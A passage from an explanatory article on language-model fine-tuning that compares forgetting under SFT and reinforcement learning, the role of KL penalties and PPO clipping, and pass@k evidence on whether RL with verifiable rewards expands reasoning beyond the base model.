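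Fresh samples help because they reflect the model's current behaviour. If the model starts to overproduce one phrasing, its next answers use that phrasing and the gradient no longer pushes as hard towards it, whereas a fixed data set keeps pushing the model towards the same texts. Chen and colleagues found that samples need not be fresh at every step. When they ran SFT in rounds, generating new answers at the start of each, Qwen models did at least as well on the new task as with ordinary SFT, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers collected during an earlier reinforcement-learning run caused only slightly more forgetting than the run itself.

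This seems to contradict the usual account of the two KL divergences, which predicts that reinforcement learning will lose more old skills because it penalises omissions lightly, while SFT penalises them heavily. Chen and colleagues reproduced both patterns with bell-shaped curves. When the model was a single curve that had to move from an old task to a new one, SFT forgot slightly less, losing 0.64 of its overlap with the old task compared with 0.70 for reinforcement learning. When the model had one curve for old knowledge and a second that could move, SFT took probability from the old curve to cover the new task, while reinforcement learning moved the second curve and left the first almost intact. The second case is the better analogy for a language model, which has many separate skills. However, reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new task was further from anything the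 model already did.

### Is a KL penalty needed?

In both papers, forgetting was generally low even without a KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues trained their language models and robot model without one. When Chen and colleagues removed their penalty (strength 0.05), the balance between new skill and forgetting stayed about the same, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions.

Current practice has moved the same way, and some 2026 recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no penalty. In TMax, the terminal-agent recipe from Lambert's group, the small penalty made collapses less severe in bad runs but lowered the reward in good ones. A developer who can save checkpoints and restart after a collapse needs that protection less.

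Many developers instead limit how far the model moves from the version that wrote the training samples. PPO's clipping is an early form of this. For each token, it compares the current probability with the probability when the model wrote it:

$$\rho=\frac{\pi(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{sampler}}(\text{token})},\qquad \text{objective}=\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

$A$ is the advantage, which is positive if the answer did better than expected. Once a token in a good answer has become 20% more likely, raising its probability further doesn't improve the objective. This limit matters because old samples stop being representative as the model changes. The problem is worse in large systems, which generate answers on separate machines whose copy of the model may be several updates behind.

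This limit does not hold the model near its original distribution. A token whose probability rises by 20% with each batch goes from 1% to 38% in 20 batches, and InstructGPT's training had 500 batches. However, the limit can keep the samples close to what the current model would produce, which both studies of forgetting found to be the important condition. It might therefore reduce forgetting indirectly, though neither study tested that.

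These recipes rely mainly on verifiable rewards, so they leave the question open for learned preferences. A right-or-wrong reward puts no more pressure on the model to change once all the sampled answers to a prompt are correct. A reward model almost always scores one answer above another, so the pressure continues, and some of it comes from the reward model's mistakes. For InstructGPT, people gave poor ratings to models trained with either no KL penalty or a very strong one. The best values of β were 0.01 to 0.02, even when training included pretraining text. Stopping the unpenalised run earlier might have worked as well, if the 2022 finding that a penalty acts like early stopping applies here.

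InstructGPT also suggests that reinforcement learning can cause substantial forgetting with some rewards. The model was trained on its own samples with a KL penalty, yet its SQuADv2 score fell from 69.8 to 52.0. The SFT stage probably caused only a small part of this drop, because a separate model still scored 65.9 after sixteen passes of SFT, and PPO started from a model with only two passes and some pretraining text mixed in.

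### What repeated sampling can solve

A model can keep its old skills and still lose solutions on the task it is learning. Researchers look for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers to a problem is correct. If each answer is right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

In practice, researchers draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ would include at least one of them:

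$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a base model solves each problem in the easier half of a test with probability 0.6 per attempt, and each problem in the harder half with probability 0.02. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities are 0.95 and zero.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 48% |
| 10 | 59% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

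The trained model is better than the base model for someone who asks once, but worse for someone who can ask many times and check the answers.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this kind of crossover in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* In mathematics, programming and questions about images, models trained with verifiable rewards solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. They concluded that the training mostly made the model more likely to find solutions the base model could already produce.

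The reward does not require such a loss. If the base model solves a problem 2% of the time, the perfect policy nearest to it raises that to 100%. But training can reinforce a correct solution only after sampling one. With five samples per prompt, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments, all five fail 90% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with identical scores. With the 64 samples that Shenfeld and colleagues used, all of them fail 27% of the time. When no sample succeeds, only updates from other problems change the probability of the rare solution, and they may well lower it.

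Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *ProRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a wide range of tasks for much longer than usual, and the trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it made. They kept a KL penalty but periodically reset the reference model to a recent checkpoint. This let the model move far from its starting point in stages, while the penalty kept training stable within each stage.

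Another objection is that the measure counts lucky guesses as successes. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 1,000 times would find the right one 63% of the time. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, and the trained model then kept its advantage at large numbers of attempts. Guessing is a weaker explanation for the crossover that Yue and colleagues also found in programming, where a solution has to pass tests.

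The results can all be right, because the studies differ in length of training, mixture of tasks and definition of success. The RL-Zero models in the Olmo study kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but they had learned little. A useful comparison would therefore report pass@k at several values of $k$ throughout training, alongside single-attempt accuracy. It would also check the reasoning on problems where a guess could be correct.
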